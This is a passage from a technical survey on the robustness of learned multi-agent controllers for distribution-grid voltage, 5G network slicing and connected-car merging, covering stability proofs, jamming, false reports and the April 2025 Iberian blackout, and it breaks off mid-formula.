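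### How reactive power moves the voltage

Shi, Qu and colleagues (2021), in *Stability Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Voltage Control*, describe a feeder with a linear approximation that ignores the power lost in the lines:

$$v=Xq+v^{\text{env}}$$

Here v lists the bus voltages, and q lists the reactive power that each bus injects (negative if it absorbs). The constant $v^{\text{env}}$ covers what the inverters' reactive power doesn't change, namely the substation voltage and the effect of the active power that panels inject and customers draw. *Stability Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Decentralized Real-Time Voltage Control* (Feng, Shi and colleagues, 2022), a later version of the work, defines v as the square of the voltage, so near the nominal value an error of 0.02 in v means the voltage is about 1% off.

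The entry $X_{ij}$ is the change in v at bus i when bus j injects one more unit of reactive power. It equals twice the total reactance, or opposition to changes in alternating current, of the lines shared by the two buses' paths to the substation. Two houses at the end of the same long line therefore affect each other strongly, while houses on separate branches from the substation have no effect on each other in this model.

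A utility that knew X exactly could calculate good corrections directly. Utilities often don't know it exactly, because operators reconfigure their networks and line properties are hard to estimate. This is a major reason for learning the corrections by trial and error.

### The active voltage control benchmark

The standard multi-agent version of this task comes from *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Active Voltage Control on Power Distribution Networks* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021). The benchmark has three simulated networks: one with 33 buses and 6 agents, one with 141 buses and 22 agents, and one with 322 buses and 38 agents. Each agent sets the reactive power of one solar inverter using measurements from its own region. The agents share a reward for keeping every bus between 0.95 and 1.05 p.u. without using much reactive power.

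The agents receive a lower reward when a voltage goes outside its limits, but nothing prevents them from causing this. *Safety Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Active Voltage Control* (2024) reviews ways to enforce the limits more strictly. Some methods add the limits to the learning problem as explicit constraints. Others pass each action through a safety layer, which uses the power network's equations to correct an unsafe action before the inverter carries it out. The safety layer needs an accurate model of the power network, or a neural network that approximates one and may be wrong.

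### Safe alone, unstable together

The following example is an illustration with invented numbers. Two inverters share the first stretch of a feeder, and their matrix is

$$X=\begin{pmatrix}0.2&0.1\\0.1&0.3\end{pmatrix}$$

At every step, each inverter lowers its reactive power by k times its own voltage error e, the amount by which v exceeds its target. If only inverter 1 makes corrections, its error becomes (1 − 0.2k)e at the next step. The error shrinks as long as the factor 1 − 0.2k lies between −1 and 1, so k must be below 10. For inverter 2 alone, the factor is 1 − 0.3k, so k must be below 6.67. Both inverters would therefore pass separate tests at k = 6.

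With both inverters active, the errors follow

$$e(t+1)=(I-kX)\,e(t)$$

where I is the identity matrix. The errors now shrink only if k is below $2/\lambda_{\max}(X)$. Here $\lambda_{\max}(X)$ is the largest eigenvalue of X, which measures the feeder's strongest response to any combination of corrections. In this case it is 0.362, so the limit is about 5.53 and k = 6 fails:

| Step | Error at bus 2, only inverter 2 active | Error at bus 1, both active | Error at bus 2, both active |
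|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 1 | −0.016 | −0.016 | −0.028 |
| 2 | 0.013 | 0.020 | 0.032 |
| 4 | 0.008 | 0.027 | 0.044 |
| 10 | 0.002 | 0.070 | 0.113 |

After ten steps the voltage at bus 2 is about 5.5% too high, and one step later it is too low by a similar amount. Both inverters overshoot, though neither is faulty, because each corrects its own voltage error in full and its neighbour's correction adds to that.

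Adding inverters lowers the limit on k. If 20 inverters were close together at the end of one line, with every entry of X near 0.2, the largest eigenvalue would be about 4 and the limit on k about 0.5, compared with 10 for a single inverter. Voltage control on a street could therefore become unstable because more households installed panels, even if nobody changed the existing inverters.

Feng and colleagues point out that ordinary droop control, which is a hand-written rule, can also become unstable if an engineer chooses the wrong settings. But in a hand-written rule, k is a number that someone can look up. A neural network's steepness varies with voltage, and training can make it very steep at voltages that rarely occurred in the simulator.

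### Building stability into the policy

Shi and colleagues deal with this by restricting the policies the agents can learn. Each inverter reads only its own voltage and chooses $u_i$, the rate at which to change its reactive power. While the voltage is within the permitted band, $u_i$ is zero. Outside the band, the policy must be monotone, meaning that the correction grows as the voltage moves further away. Training can produce any curve that meets this condition.

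The proof uses a Lyapunov function, a quantity that is never negative and keeps falling until the system settles. A ball rolling in a bowl with friction loses energy in much the same way. For the feeder, Shi and colleagues use

$$V=\tfrac12\,u^{\top}Xu$$

which is positive whenever any inverter is making a correction. Let $s_i$ be the steepness of inverter i's policy at its present voltage and $\dot v_i$ the rate at which that voltage is changing. Since $u_i$ falls by $s_i$ for each unit that $v_i$ rises, and $\dot v=Xu$, the rate of change of V is

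$$\frac{dV}{dt}=-\sum_i s_i\,\dot v_i^{\,2}$$

No term in the sum can be negative if the policies are monotone, so V never rises. A further step in the proof shows that V can't settle above zero. It reaches zero only when all the inverters have stopped correcting, which means every bus with an inverter is back within the band. The argument works for the X of any feeder whose lines have positive reactance, even one that nobody has mapped accurately.

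But the two inverters in the example are monotone too, and they fail at k = 6. The difference is that the 2021 proof assumes continuous corrections, while the example makes them in steps. Feng and colleagues extended the proof to a time step of length ΔT. In the simplest form of their condition, every policy must satisfy

$$0<s_i<\frac{2}{\Delta T\,\lambda_{\max}(X)}$$

In the example, correcting ten times as often would raise the limit from 5.53 to 55.3. *Decentralized Safe Reinforcement Learning for Voltage Control* (Cui, Li and Zhang, 2021) also guarantees stability by restricting the policies. According to Feng and colleagues, that guarantee is local, meaning it covers only starting points near the settled state, while their own covers any starting point.

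Feng and colleagues build the lower limit into the neural network. Each hidden unit switches on at a certain voltage and changes the steepness of the curve from there on, and a constraint keeps the running total of these changes positive. They don't build in the upper limit, arguing that real inverters update thousands of times a second and so nearly always satisfy it, but they checked it for every policy they trained. Checking it requires X, so the method still needs some model of the network. The margin can also be small. The simulated inverters made one correction per second, and on the 13-bus feeder the condition requires more than 0.82 per second.

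*Safety Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Active Voltage Control* classifies the stability-constrained method as single-agent and centralised, but in the algorithm Feng and colleagues published, each inverter has its own policy, critic and store of experience. However, each critic learns from the cost at its own bus rather than from the shared reward usual in cooperative MARL. The restriction on the agents' policies makes their corrections compatible.

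### Results in simulation

Both papers compare three kinds of controller. One is a linear rule, like the one in the example but with a dead band. The other two are neural networks, one with the monotone restriction and one without, both trained with deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), the single-agent algorithm that MADDPG extends. Each test used 500 scenarios in which the voltage started outside the 5% band. A run failed if the voltage at any bus with an inverter was still outside the band at the end.

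| Feeder | Average steps to recover: linear | Average steps: monotone | Average steps: unrestricted | Unrestricted runs that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56 buses, 5 inverters (Shi and colleagues) | 48.4 | 32.0 | 42.9 | 30–40% |
| 13 buses, 3 inverters, single-phase | 5.3 | 4.5 | 6.6 | about 4% |
| 123 buses, 14 inverters, single-phase | 41.3 | 32.4 | 73.9 | about 63% |
| 13 buses, an inverter at every bus but the substation, three-phase | 19.8 | 14.6 | 73.3 | 66% |
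| 123 buses, 14 inverters, three-phase | 18.2 | 12.7 | 59.8 | 57.2% |

The monotone policies never failed in these simulations, which included the line losses that the proof ignores, so the result adds evidence beyond the proof. The failure rates of the unrestricted policies are striking because the conditions were ordinary, with too much solar power on sunny days and heavy load in the evenings, but no sensor faults or attacks.

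The unrestricted policies were faster when they succeeded. On the three-phase 123-bus feeder, they averaged 6.1 steps in their successful runs, while the monotone policies averaged 12.7 over all runs. Feng and colleagues see a trade-off between stability and the flexibility of the neural network. They may be right, but the comparison is biased because the runs in which an unrestricted policy succeeded were probably easier. A fair comparison would use the monotone policies' average for those same runs.

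On the 13-bus feeder, Feng and colleagues also tested a central model predictive controller that had the exact matrix X. Recovery took 4.55 steps on average with this controller and 4.47 with the monotone policies. That difference is small relative to the variation in recovery times, so local controllers with one measurement each did about as well as a central controller with all the measurements. The local controllers calculated an action in 0.37 milliseconds, compared with 450 milliseconds for the central controller.

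The group has since tested the method on a 13-bus network using a real-time grid simulator at UC San Diego's testbed, according to the university's *Stability-constrained Learning* page.

### What the proof assumes

Above all, the proof assumes that the measurements are true. If an attacker adds a constant δ to an inverter's reading, the policy acts on v + δ. This false reading rises and falls exactly as the true voltage does, so the proof still guarantees that the reading will return to the band, but the true voltage will differ from the reading by δ. With a reading that is 0.1 p.u. too high, the inverter does nothing when the true voltage is between 0.85 and 0.95 p.u.

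As with the neighbour-feedback law for microgrids, the weakness comes from keeping a running total of past errors, which lets false data move the feeder's voltage. Feng and colleagues used the running total to keep the feeder stable, because earlier work had shown that a local controller that sets reactive power directly from the present voltage can't stabilise a feeder against every disturbance.

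More training wouldn't fix this. An inverter that reads 1.10 p.u. because of an attack receives the same input as one whose voltage really is 1.10 p.u., so a policy that depends only on that number must respond the same way to both. An inverter needs more information to tell them apart, for instance from its neighbours. *Stability Constrained Voltage Control in Distribution Grids with Arbitrary Communication Infrastructure* (2025) extends the approach to inverters that exchange data, replacing the condition on each policy with a looser one on the whole team. Shared data might help an inverter recognise a false reading, but it could also spread one, as in microgrids.

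The proof also assumes that the inverters can supply or absorb as much reactive power as the policy asks for. A real inverter has a fixed total capacity S and must fit its active power P into it, which leaves at most

$$Q_{\max}=\sqrt{S^2-P^2}$$

for reactive power. An inverter sized exactly for the peak output of its panels has nothing left on a bright noon, when the voltage is likely to be highest. If its capacity is 10% larger, it can still absorb about 46% of its active output. Buses without an inverter are outside the guarantee altogether, as Feng and colleagues acknowledge. On their 123-bus feeders, that is all but 14 of the buses.

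Finally, shared voltage control relies on every inverter following the rules. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for DER Cyber-Attack Mitigation*, Roberts, Ngo and colleagues (2020) consider an attacker who makes the voltage oscillate by changing the settings of some inverters. Manufacturers and service companies can often adjust large numbers of inverters remotely, so a single break-in could reach all of them. In the proposed defence, each remaining inverter measures how strongly its voltage is oscillating and adjusts its own response to reduce the oscillation, without trying to detect the intruder.

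In the two-inverter example, suppose the attacker raises inverter 2 to k = 6.5. The feeder becomes stable again if inverter 1 lowers its own k below 1.33. Above k = 6.67, inverter 2 is unstable by itself, and inverter 1 can no longer help by lowering its own k.

Roberts and colleagues train one agent on the average of the inverters' observations and then install a copy in each inverter. This makes training easier, but the agent is never trained on local readings that differ between inverters.

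### Training one agent under attack

Adversarial training, which trains a policy against deliberately harmful disturbances, addresses false readings more directly. *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control* (Chung and Zhang, 2026) applies it to a simulated 123-bus network with 20 solar installations, along with batteries, capacitors and transformers that can adjust the voltage. A single agent receives the network's voltage readings and sets all the devices once an hour.

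The attacker can shift each voltage reading by up to 0.1. It uses full access to the agent's neural network to calculate false readings that push the agent towards the action with the lowest estimated value. One version of the attack calculates these readings in a single large step. A stronger version, projected gradient descent, takes up to 20 small steps and recalculates the best direction each time.

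Over 50 simulated days, an agent with ordinary training caused 650 voltage violations without an attack, 3,000 under the single-step attack and 5,437 under the stronger one. An agent trained against the single-step attack caused none under that attack but 257 under the stronger one. An agent trained against the stronger attack caused none under either attack.

The ordinary agent's average reward fell to −23.3 under the single-step attack but only to −20.0 under the stronger attack, even though the stronger attack caused far more violations. An operator who compared the attacks by their effect on reward would have prepared for the attack that caused fewer violations.

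The drop from 5,437 violations to zero probably overstates the benefit of adversarial training. The ordinary agent wasn't very good even in calm conditions, when it had about one violation every two hours. The two adversarially trained agents also scored higher than it without an attack, and Chung and Zhang suggest that practising with altered readings made them explore more. Part of their advantage under attack may therefore come from better control in general. The tests also used the same types of attack as the training, with the same limit of 0.1, so they don't show what happens when an attacker exceeds that limit or forges the commands to the devices.

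It is even less clear what the result means for a team. A single agent with readings from across the network might notice that one voltage doesn't fit the others, which an agent with only local readings can't do. Chung and Zhang cite a multi-agent method by Yang, Liu and Wu (2024) that trains solar inverters to change their actions as little as possible when their observations are slightly wrong. Like any policy made less sensitive to its observations, this one also responds more weakly to real changes.

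Pan, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training*, found that learned attacks cut the performance of competition-winning grid agents by more than 90%, and that adversarial training helped. These were also single agents, and they had a different task, rearranging the connections between power lines.

### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

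The blackout that hit continental Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 shows what can happen when a power system loses control of its voltage, although no learned controller was involved. ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European transmission system operators, describes it in briefing slides as the most severe blackout in Europe in over 20 years and the first of its kind caused by overvoltage. Spain lost 25,638 MW of load and Portugal 5,900 MW in a cascade of about 90 seconds, according to the trade publication Digital Substation. Restoring supply took 16 hours in Spain and 12 in Portugal.

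In March 2026, a panel of 49 experts published its final report on the blackout of 28 April 2025. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* page lists many contributing factors, including oscillations, gaps in the control of voltage and reactive power, and generators in Spain that rapidly reduced their output or disconnected. According to ENTSO-E, these factors together led to fast voltage increases and cascading disconnections. In the slides, the final sequence starts at 12:32:57 with 355 MW of generation in Granada, including wind and solar plants. The blackout followed at 12:33.

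Most Spanish wind and solar plants at the time ran at a fixed power factor, which keeps reactive power in a fixed proportion to active power. They didn't absorb more reactive power when the voltage rose, as the inverters in the benchmark would, and many of them disconnected. The early shutdowns particularly affected inverter-based plants, according to pv Europe's *Expert report identifies causes of Iberian blackout*. Many small rooftop inverters also switched off because of overvoltage, according to manufacturers' data reported in World Game Workshop's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout*. Rooftop systems can experience high voltage even when the transmission grid is within its limits.

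Disconnection protects a plant's equipment, but it can raise the voltage for the rest of the network. A plant that was absorbing reactive power stops doing so. The transmission lines also carry less power, and lightly loaded lines produce surplus reactive power. Suppose ten plants each lower the voltage by 0.01 p.u. and disconnect at 1.10 p.u. If the voltage is 1.095 p.u. and one plant disconnects for an unrelated reason, the voltage rises to 1.105 p.u. and the other nine disconnect too.

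Maturana and Blackburn (2026) report for Euronews that the blackout raised doubts about Spain's dependence on renewable energy, which the government and some experts rejected. The panel's findings better support the view that the problem was how the system managed voltage. Solar plants might well have helped by adjusting their reactive power to the voltage, and hand-written rules can do that without learning.

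The stability proof for learned controllers assumes that every inverter stays connected while the voltage recovers, but the blackout suggests that this may not hold. Feng and colleagues started their simulations with voltages 5% to 15% away from nominal, and on the single-phase 123-bus feeder the monotone policies took 32 seconds on average to restore them. An inverter set to disconnect after two seconds above 1.10 p.u. could switch off long before then and stop contributing to the correction. Tests of these controllers need to include the disconnection settings of real inverters, because a feeder that recovers with all its inverters connected may not recover after some switch off.

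## Dividing 5G radio capacity among services under interference and false reports

A base station divides a limited band of radio frequencies among the phones, sensors and vehicles around it. It allocates the band in physical resource blocks, each a narrow strip of frequencies for a very short time. A 5G operator can reserve a share of these blocks, called a network slice, for one kind of service. A service level agreement sets out the speed, delay and reliability that the operator promises for the slice. Slices affect each other, much as inverters on one feeder do, because a block given to one slice is unavailable to the rest.

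### Promises, and the software that keeps them

Wang, Choi and Chen (2026), in *CoSlice*, used these targets for the three standard types of slice:

| Type of slice | Typical use | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Enhanced mobile broadband | Video | At least 3.5 megabits per second for each active user |
| Ultra-reliable low-latency communication | Gaming, remote control | Delay and variation in delay below 5 milliseconds, under 0.5% of data packets lost |
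| Massive machine-type communication | Sensors | At least 90% of events delivered, delay below 20 milliseconds, under 10% of packets lost |

Operators have traditionally bought base stations as sealed units, with hardware and control software from one vendor. The open radio access network (O-RAN) splits the base station into parts with standard interfaces, so software from other companies can control it. Fast control applications, called xApps, act every 10 milliseconds to 1 second, while slower ones, called rApps, set longer-term policy. According to *Rogue Cell* (Aizikovich, Mimran and colleagues, 2025), the controller that runs the fast applications can affect service for hundreds or thousands of devices. The base station still assigns blocks to individual devices, about once a millisecond.

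### One agent per slice

A single learning agent could set the shares of all the slices. Wang, Choi and Chen argue that this makes it hard to specialise, because a video slice needs speed and a remote-control slice needs short delays. CoSlice therefore gives each slice its own agent, which observes only that slice's traffic and service quality and requests a number of blocks. The agent's cost has two parts, the share of blocks it requests and the extent to which its slice misses its targets:

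$$\ell_i^{\text{SLA}}=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{M}_i|}\sum_{m\in\mathcal{M}_i}\left[\frac{s_m\,(x_m-x_m^{\text{sla}})}{x_m^{\text{sla}}}\right]^{+}$$

Here $\mathcal{M}_i$ is the set of targets for slice i, $x_m$ is a measured value and $x_m^{\text{sla}}$ is its target. The sign $s_m$ is +1 where lower is better and −1 where higher is better, and the plus outside the bracket turns negative values into zero. A video user who gets 2.8 megabits per second against a target of 3.5 has a violation of 0.2. A low-latency slice with a delay of 6 milliseconds that meets its other two targets has a violation of 0.2 divided by 3, or about 0.07.

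A language model coordinates the agents. It reads summaries of the whole network at longer intervals and adjusts how much weight each agent gives to meeting its targets and to saving blocks. The common aim has to come from this coordinator, because each agent minimises its own cost and there is no shared team reward. Wang, Choi and Chen prove that, under certain assumptions, an equilibrium exists in which no agent could lower its expected cost by changing only its own policy. Their proof that training approaches this equilibrium assumes that the cost is a convex function of each policy's parameters, which is generally false for neural networks.

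CoSlice ran on working 5G software, with a simulator in place of the radio link. The three-slice test had four video users, five gaming users and a stream of sensor events. Compared with the best of four other methods, CoSlice reduced the average violation by 19.4% and the 95th percentile, which only the worst 5% of measurements exceed, by 30.2%. The 99th percentile fell by 0.2%, so the worst moments, which matter most where failure is dangerous, hardly improved. With six slices, the reductions were 37.9%, 37.4% and 12.7%, although the video-on-demand and gaming slices did worse than under some other methods.

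The only disturbance in these tests was the traffic, which moved between low, medium and high load with occasional bursts. Wang, Choi and Chen didn't test jamming, a failed agent or a false report. As safeguards, their system limits how much the coordinator can change the weights each time and keeps the old weights if the coordinator's output is unreadable.

CoSlice would be worth testing with a faulty agent that requests too many blocks. When requests exceed the available blocks, the system scales them all down in proportion. For example, if 100 blocks are available and three agents request 50, 40 and 30, they receive about 42, 33 and 25. If a fault makes the first agent request 100, it receives about 59, and the others receive about 24 and 18. The coordinator could respond by changing the weights, but a faulty agent might ignore them.

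### A jammer that learns

*Robust Network Slicing* (Wang, Gursoy and Velipasalar, 2023) is an early study of both attack and defence. It simulates five base stations, each with its own agent, serving 30 moving users over 16 channels. Each agent assigns up to eight channels to as many as four requests at a time. Neighbouring base stations interfere with each other when they use the same channel, so the agents train with a central critic to maximise the sum of their rewards. A request that finishes in time adds its size to the reward, and one that fails subtracts the same amount.

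The speed of a channel depends on how strong the signal is compared with everything else the receiver picks up:

$$r=\log_2\!\left(1+\frac{S}{I+J+N}\right)$$

S is the signal, I the interference from other base stations, J the jamming and N the background noise. With S = 6, N = 1 and no interference or jamming, the channel carries 2.8 bits per symbol. Jamming as strong as the signal cuts this to 0.89. The minimum that a request needs in the simulation ranges from 0.8 to 1 bit per symbol, so a request that is given only this channel could fail.

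The jammer has information about the positions of the base stations but not about the users, their requests, the channel conditions or the agents' policies. It can monitor radio activity and, in every other time step, jam up to eight channels at the same power per channel as a base station. It learns which channels to jam through reinforcement learning.

In a first comparison, the learned jammer reduced the share of completed requests from 93.3% to 73.9%. A jammer that followed a simple rule reduced it to 82.4%, a drop more than half as large. The base station nearest the learned jammer completed only 67% of its requests. Wang, Gursoy and Velipasalar took these measurements after the agents had adapted to the jamming, so the loss just after an attack begins may well be greater.

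### Defending with several policies

A jammer can learn the habits of a team that always follows the same policy. The proposed defence trains an ensemble of five policies and picks one at random at each step. It chooses the probabilities by estimating a Nash equilibrium, a mixture that the opponent can't exploit further by changing its own behaviour. Five near-identical policies would be no harder to predict than one, so the training reward for policy e includes a penalty for similarity:

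$$R_e=u-\zeta\sum_{e'\ne e}\sigma_{e'}\,\rho(e,e')$$

Here u is the payoff, $\sigma_{e'}$ is the probability of using another policy e′, ρ is the number of channels that both policies would choose, and ζ scales the penalty. For example, if ζ is 0.5 and a policy shares five channels with another policy that the team uses 40% of the time, the first policy's reward falls by one point.

The main test gave these shares of completed requests:

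| Jammer | Power per channel | One policy | Ensemble of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 94.8% | 95.2% |
| One learned policy | Same as a base station | 73.7% | 84.9% |
| Ensemble of two | Same as a base station | 72.6% | 78.8% |
| One learned policy | A million times higher | 58.8% | 76.5% |
| Ensemble of two | A million times higher | 55.4% | 76.8% |

The defence recovered just over half of the loss against a jammer with the same power as a base station when the jammer had one policy, and a little over a quarter when the jammer also had an ensemble. Two other ensemble methods recovered much less against the single-policy jammer at this power, with completion rates of about 77%. At the higher power, the defence recovered about half of the loss against either jammer. The defence did not reduce performance without jamming.

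Wang, Gursoy and Velipasalar conclude that the contest converges to an equilibrium over all possible ensembles. Their simulations can't establish this, because they cover only five defending policies and at most two attacking ones. As with the voltage attacks on microgrids, the loss caused by one learned jammer is a lower bound on the loss a jammer could cause. Random behaviour also seemed to protect the learned microgrid controllers, until the attacker got around the randomness by training on a different controller. A similar test here would train the jammer on another slicing method and then use it against the ensemble.

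### After the jamming stops

In *Adversarial Attacks in AI-Driven RAN Slicing*, Tashman and Cherkaoui (2026) also examined recovery. They simulated one base station with a single learning agent, so their results apply to learned slicing but not to cooperation among agents. The base station has 11 resource blocks, of which broadband needs five, the low-latency slice three and the sensor slice one.

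The jammer can disrupt up to five blocks at a time. It can observe radio activity and detect failed transmissions, but it can't see or alter the agent's internal data. It can still influence what the agent learns, because the agent keeps training while it operates and every jammed transmission lowers its reward.

The jammer learned to mostly avoid the broadband slice, since disrupting it would use the jammer's whole budget. It could disrupt both of the other slices with four blocks, and both suffered severe violations of their service agreements. Broadband recovered fastest once the attack stopped. The agent's reward eventually returned to the level of an agent that had never been attacked. Tashman and Cherkaoui plot the violations and the recovery as curves but describe the recovery period only as "nonnegligible", so operators have no specific recovery time to plan around.

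The terms of the agreements help explain why the low-latency slice is so fragile. The simulation judges each slice over the last 20 time steps, and at least 95% of the low-latency slice's requests must succeed. It makes about eight requests in that time, so one failure lowers its success rate to 87.5% and puts it in violation until the failure is more than 20 steps old. Broadband makes about 12 requests and needs only 85% to succeed, so one failure does not put it in violation.

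The settings also suggest that some of the recovery time was avoidable. The three slices together need nine of the 11 blocks, so a fixed rule could serve every request, and the slices would meet their agreements again within 20 steps after the jamming stopped. Any longer delay would come from what the agent had learned during the attack. Tashman and Cherkaoui didn't test a fixed rule or an agent that stops learning once it is in operation. Either test would show how much harm the continued training does.

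### A cell that lies about itself

The attack in *Rogue Cell* uses false reports, without jamming, to manipulate traffic steering, which decides which cell each device connects to. Cells regularly report their condition to the controller. One application there predicts the service quality each cell would offer a device, and another moves devices based on those predictions. The cells may belong to different companies, and a company that earns money for each device it serves has a reason to exaggerate the condition of its cells.

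Aizikovich and colleagues assume that the adversary runs one cell, can change that cell's reports and knows how the steering works. They simulated six cells and 50 devices, connected to real O-RAN controller software. The dishonest cell served 10.6 devices on average, compared with 4.3 when it reported honestly. They call this 248.5% greater, but that figure is the ratio of the two averages, and the increase is about 150%. The worst-affected neighbouring cell dropped from 14.3 devices to 8.2.

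The deceived application uses statistical forecasting rather than reinforcement learning, but learned steering has a similar weakness. Aizikovich and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which manipulated measurements from users' devices cut a reinforcement learning policy's coverage by up to 50%. Training against such attacks made the policy more robust.

They also built a detector that learns how each cell's reports normally relate to those of the rest of the network and raises an alarm when a report doesn't fit. In the test it caught every false report, with an overall accuracy of 99.2%. Judging by the published figures, it also flagged about 1% of honest reports. Roughly 18% of the test reports were false. If only one in 1,000 were false in a real network, the detector would raise about ten false alarms for every false report it caught.

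Requiring several suspicious reports in a row before raising an alarm removed the false alarms in the test but made the detector miss some attacks. The detector was trained only on data without false reports, but the researchers chose the alarm threshold that gave the best test score, which requires known examples of the attack. An operator would have to set the threshold without knowing what the next attack looks like.

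### Applications that work correctly and still conflict

Control applications can work against each other even when all reports are accurate. *Confidence-Aware xApp Conflict Triage in Open RAN* (2026) studies a common conflict between an application that saves energy and one that maintains coverage. If the energy application lowers a cell's power at night, the coverage application measures weak signals at the edge of the cell and raises the power again, which prompts the energy application to lower it. Each application works as designed, but phones near the edge keep losing and regaining a good signal. The same problem occurred with the two inverters that were each stable alone but unstable together.

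Sinha, Dzaferagic and colleagues (2026), in *Experimental Classification of xApp Conflicts in O-RAN*, produced a conflict on real radio equipment with five phones. One application divided the capacity among three slices, starting from shares of 34%, 33% and 33%. Another guaranteed one phone in each slice 40% of the total. No slice could reach 40%, because the first application added at most five percentage points to a share, and the three guarantees totalled 120%.

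In a run of about 17 minutes, Sinha and colleagues' detector logged 147 cases of a guarantee above its slice's share, 49 cases of guarantees above the total capacity and 11 cases of a share that kept changing back and forth. The first two counts are poor evidence of how often such conflicts would occur in practice. The researchers set up the conflict on purpose, and the detector ignored repeats within 20 seconds, so the counts mostly reflect the length of the run. Both applications followed hand-written rules. Conflicts would be harder to foresee with a learned application, because it would have no written rule setting a value such as 40% that people could check.

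The base station software also treated each slice's maximum share as a weighting instead of a hard limit, so slices exceeded their maximum in 39% of the measurements during the first 150 control cycles of the long run. An agent trained in a simulator with hard limits would be wrong about the effect of its own actions.

One remedy is to test applications together before installing them. *Twin-Fidelity-Aware Resolution of Direct xApp Conflicts in Open RAN* (2026) describes PACIFISTA, a system that measures conflicts in a test environment and decides which applications may run together. PACIFISTA doesn't resolve individual conflicts during operation. *Predicting Conflict Impact on Performance in O-RAN* (2026) adds that such methods can't verify whether the remaining performance loss is tolerable.

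Intervening in every conflict would be wasteful too. *Cost-Aware Conflict Triage for xApp Control Conflicts in Open RAN* (2026) simulated four applications and weighed the cost of each intervention against its benefit. The method corrected 19.8% of the conflicts, put off a decision on 66.8% and tolerated the rest. By the paper's own measure, each intervention was worth 3.9 times as much as when always intervening.

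### What operators have tried on live networks

Several operators have tested learned radio control outside the laboratory. Samsung and the Japanese operator KDDI ran a trial from late 2025 on hundreds of live cells in and around Tokyo, according to Advanced Television's *Samsung, KDDI validate AI-powered RAN optimisation on live 5G SA* (2026). A model analysed conditions at each site and recommended settings for each cell. Average download speeds at peak hours rose by 31%. Ericsson (2026) reported a large-scale trial with T-Mobile in the United States, in which a neural network predicted changing radio conditions. This increased the data carried on the same frequencies by close to 10% compared with hand-written rules.

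T-Mobile and Ericsson also tested learned steering of radio beams in New York City, where downloads were reportedly 16% faster at peak hours. TechRadar's *'This is a wow moment'* notes that the figures come from the company and that T-Mobile didn't state how many sites were involved. Deutsche Telekom (2026) has so far reported only laboratory results from its work with Nokia and Nvidia, and a field trial is to follow.

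The models in these accounts only predict, estimate or recommend, and none of the accounts describes a team of reinforcement learning agents dividing capacity among slices. VodafoneThree's trial in the UK is also limited in size. It will start in a laboratory and then move to selected sites, according to Observer's *Nokia CEO Justin Hotard Takes His Nvidia-Backed Network Pitch to VodafoneThree* (2026).

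Explicit safeguards are harder to find. The accounts of the KDDI and Ericsson trials omit how far the model may change a setting and what takes over if it fails. Such limits may exist, since an announcement about speed could leave them out. Aira Technologies (2026) comes closest to describing a safeguard, reporting that Ericsson's automation platform has built-in conflict management and keeps actions traceable. The platform ran an AI-written control application in a test environment modelled on AT&T's network. The trials' published gains come from ordinary operation, so they don't show how the models would respond to jamming or false reports.

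### The cost of a failure

When slicing fails, most phone users see a frozen video or a slow page, and they can try again. Overvoltage in a grid can damage equipment and disconnect other plants within seconds, and Spain needed 16 hours to restore supply after the April 2025 blackout. By this comparison, an operator could reasonably accept more risk from learned control in a mobile network than in a grid.

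None of the slicing studies treats emergency calls as a separate service. Suppose these calls failed as often as requests did at the base station nearest the 2023 jammer, about one time in three. If each attempt were independent, three in a row would fail about 3.5% of the time. But a caller close to the jammer might fail every time, and a network-wide average would hide this. In many countries, a phone can place an emergency call through any operator's network. This helps if one operator's controller fails, but it may not help against a jammer that covers several networks' frequencies.

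Radio failures can also cause other infrastructure to fail. In *Cyber Resilience in Next-Generation Networks*, Farooq and Zhu (2026) list power grids, transport and remote healthcare among the systems that rely on these networks. They warn that interruptions of milliseconds can be catastrophic for the most delay-sensitive uses, and that vulnerable control applications could spread faulty policies through the whole radio network.

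The harm from losing radio capacity depends on the system using it. Solar inverters that respond only to their own voltage would keep working during a radio outage, while the PowerNet agents, which use messages from their neighbours, would lose part of their input. Cars that rely on a radio link to coordinate a merge would have only seconds to adapt.

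## Connected cars merging onto a motorway with faulty observations

A car on a motorway slip road has to match the speed of the traffic and find a gap before its lane runs out. Human drivers work out who goes first by watching each other. Connected automated vehicles can also exchange positions and speeds by radio, so cars on the motorway can open a gap before the merging car arrives. Each car's controller depends on data about neighbouring cars, and at motorway speed an error in that data can lead to a collision within a second or two.

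### The merging task

*Z-Merge* (Ibork, Won and Das, 2026) gives each learning car three sources of information. The car's own sensors measure its speed, acceleration, lane and time to the merging point. Nearby cars send the same figures about themselves by radio, along with their positions. A roadside unit, which is a fixed radio station, adds the average speed and density of traffic on the ramp, in the merging area and upstream of it, plus the length of any queues. The car can then change lane, accelerate, brake or choose a gap of 5 to 20 metres to the next car.

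Each car has its own reward, but part of it depends on the average speed of all traffic and on the queues, so a car that forces its way in and makes others brake loses reward too. The rest of the reward depends on safety, comfort, needless lane changes and whether the car gets stuck at the end of the ramp.

Faulty data in one car can disturb other cars whose data is accurate. Shi, Pei and colleagues (2025) show this with four simulated cars in *Fault-Tolerant MARL for CAVs under Observation Perturbations for Highway On-Ramp Merging*. In one run, car 4 received false data that made car 2 seem closer and slower than it was. Car 4 braked, cars 1 and 3 braked in turn, and car 3 reached the merging point far behind schedule. In another run, car 4 saw a larger gap than there was and hit car 2 two time steps later.

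Only car 4 had false data in the first run. The other two reacted to its braking, which was real, so more accurate sensors on those two cars would not have prevented the delay.

### Learning which errors do harm

Shi and colleagues use four cars on a single-lane road with a single-lane ramp. Each car observes itself and up to four neighbours, one ahead and one behind in each lane, and chooses its acceleration. All the cars use the same policy, trained with a modified version of MADDPG. The cars lose a point at every step and receive a penalty for a collision, a bonus for finishing early and a reward for a suitable speed. A run succeeds when all four have passed a set point, which takes about 18 steps.

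In the fault model, chance decides which car receives false data and which neighbour the data concern. The observed position and speed of that neighbour then become

$$f(o,b)=o+\mathrm{clip}(b,-\epsilon,\epsilon)$$

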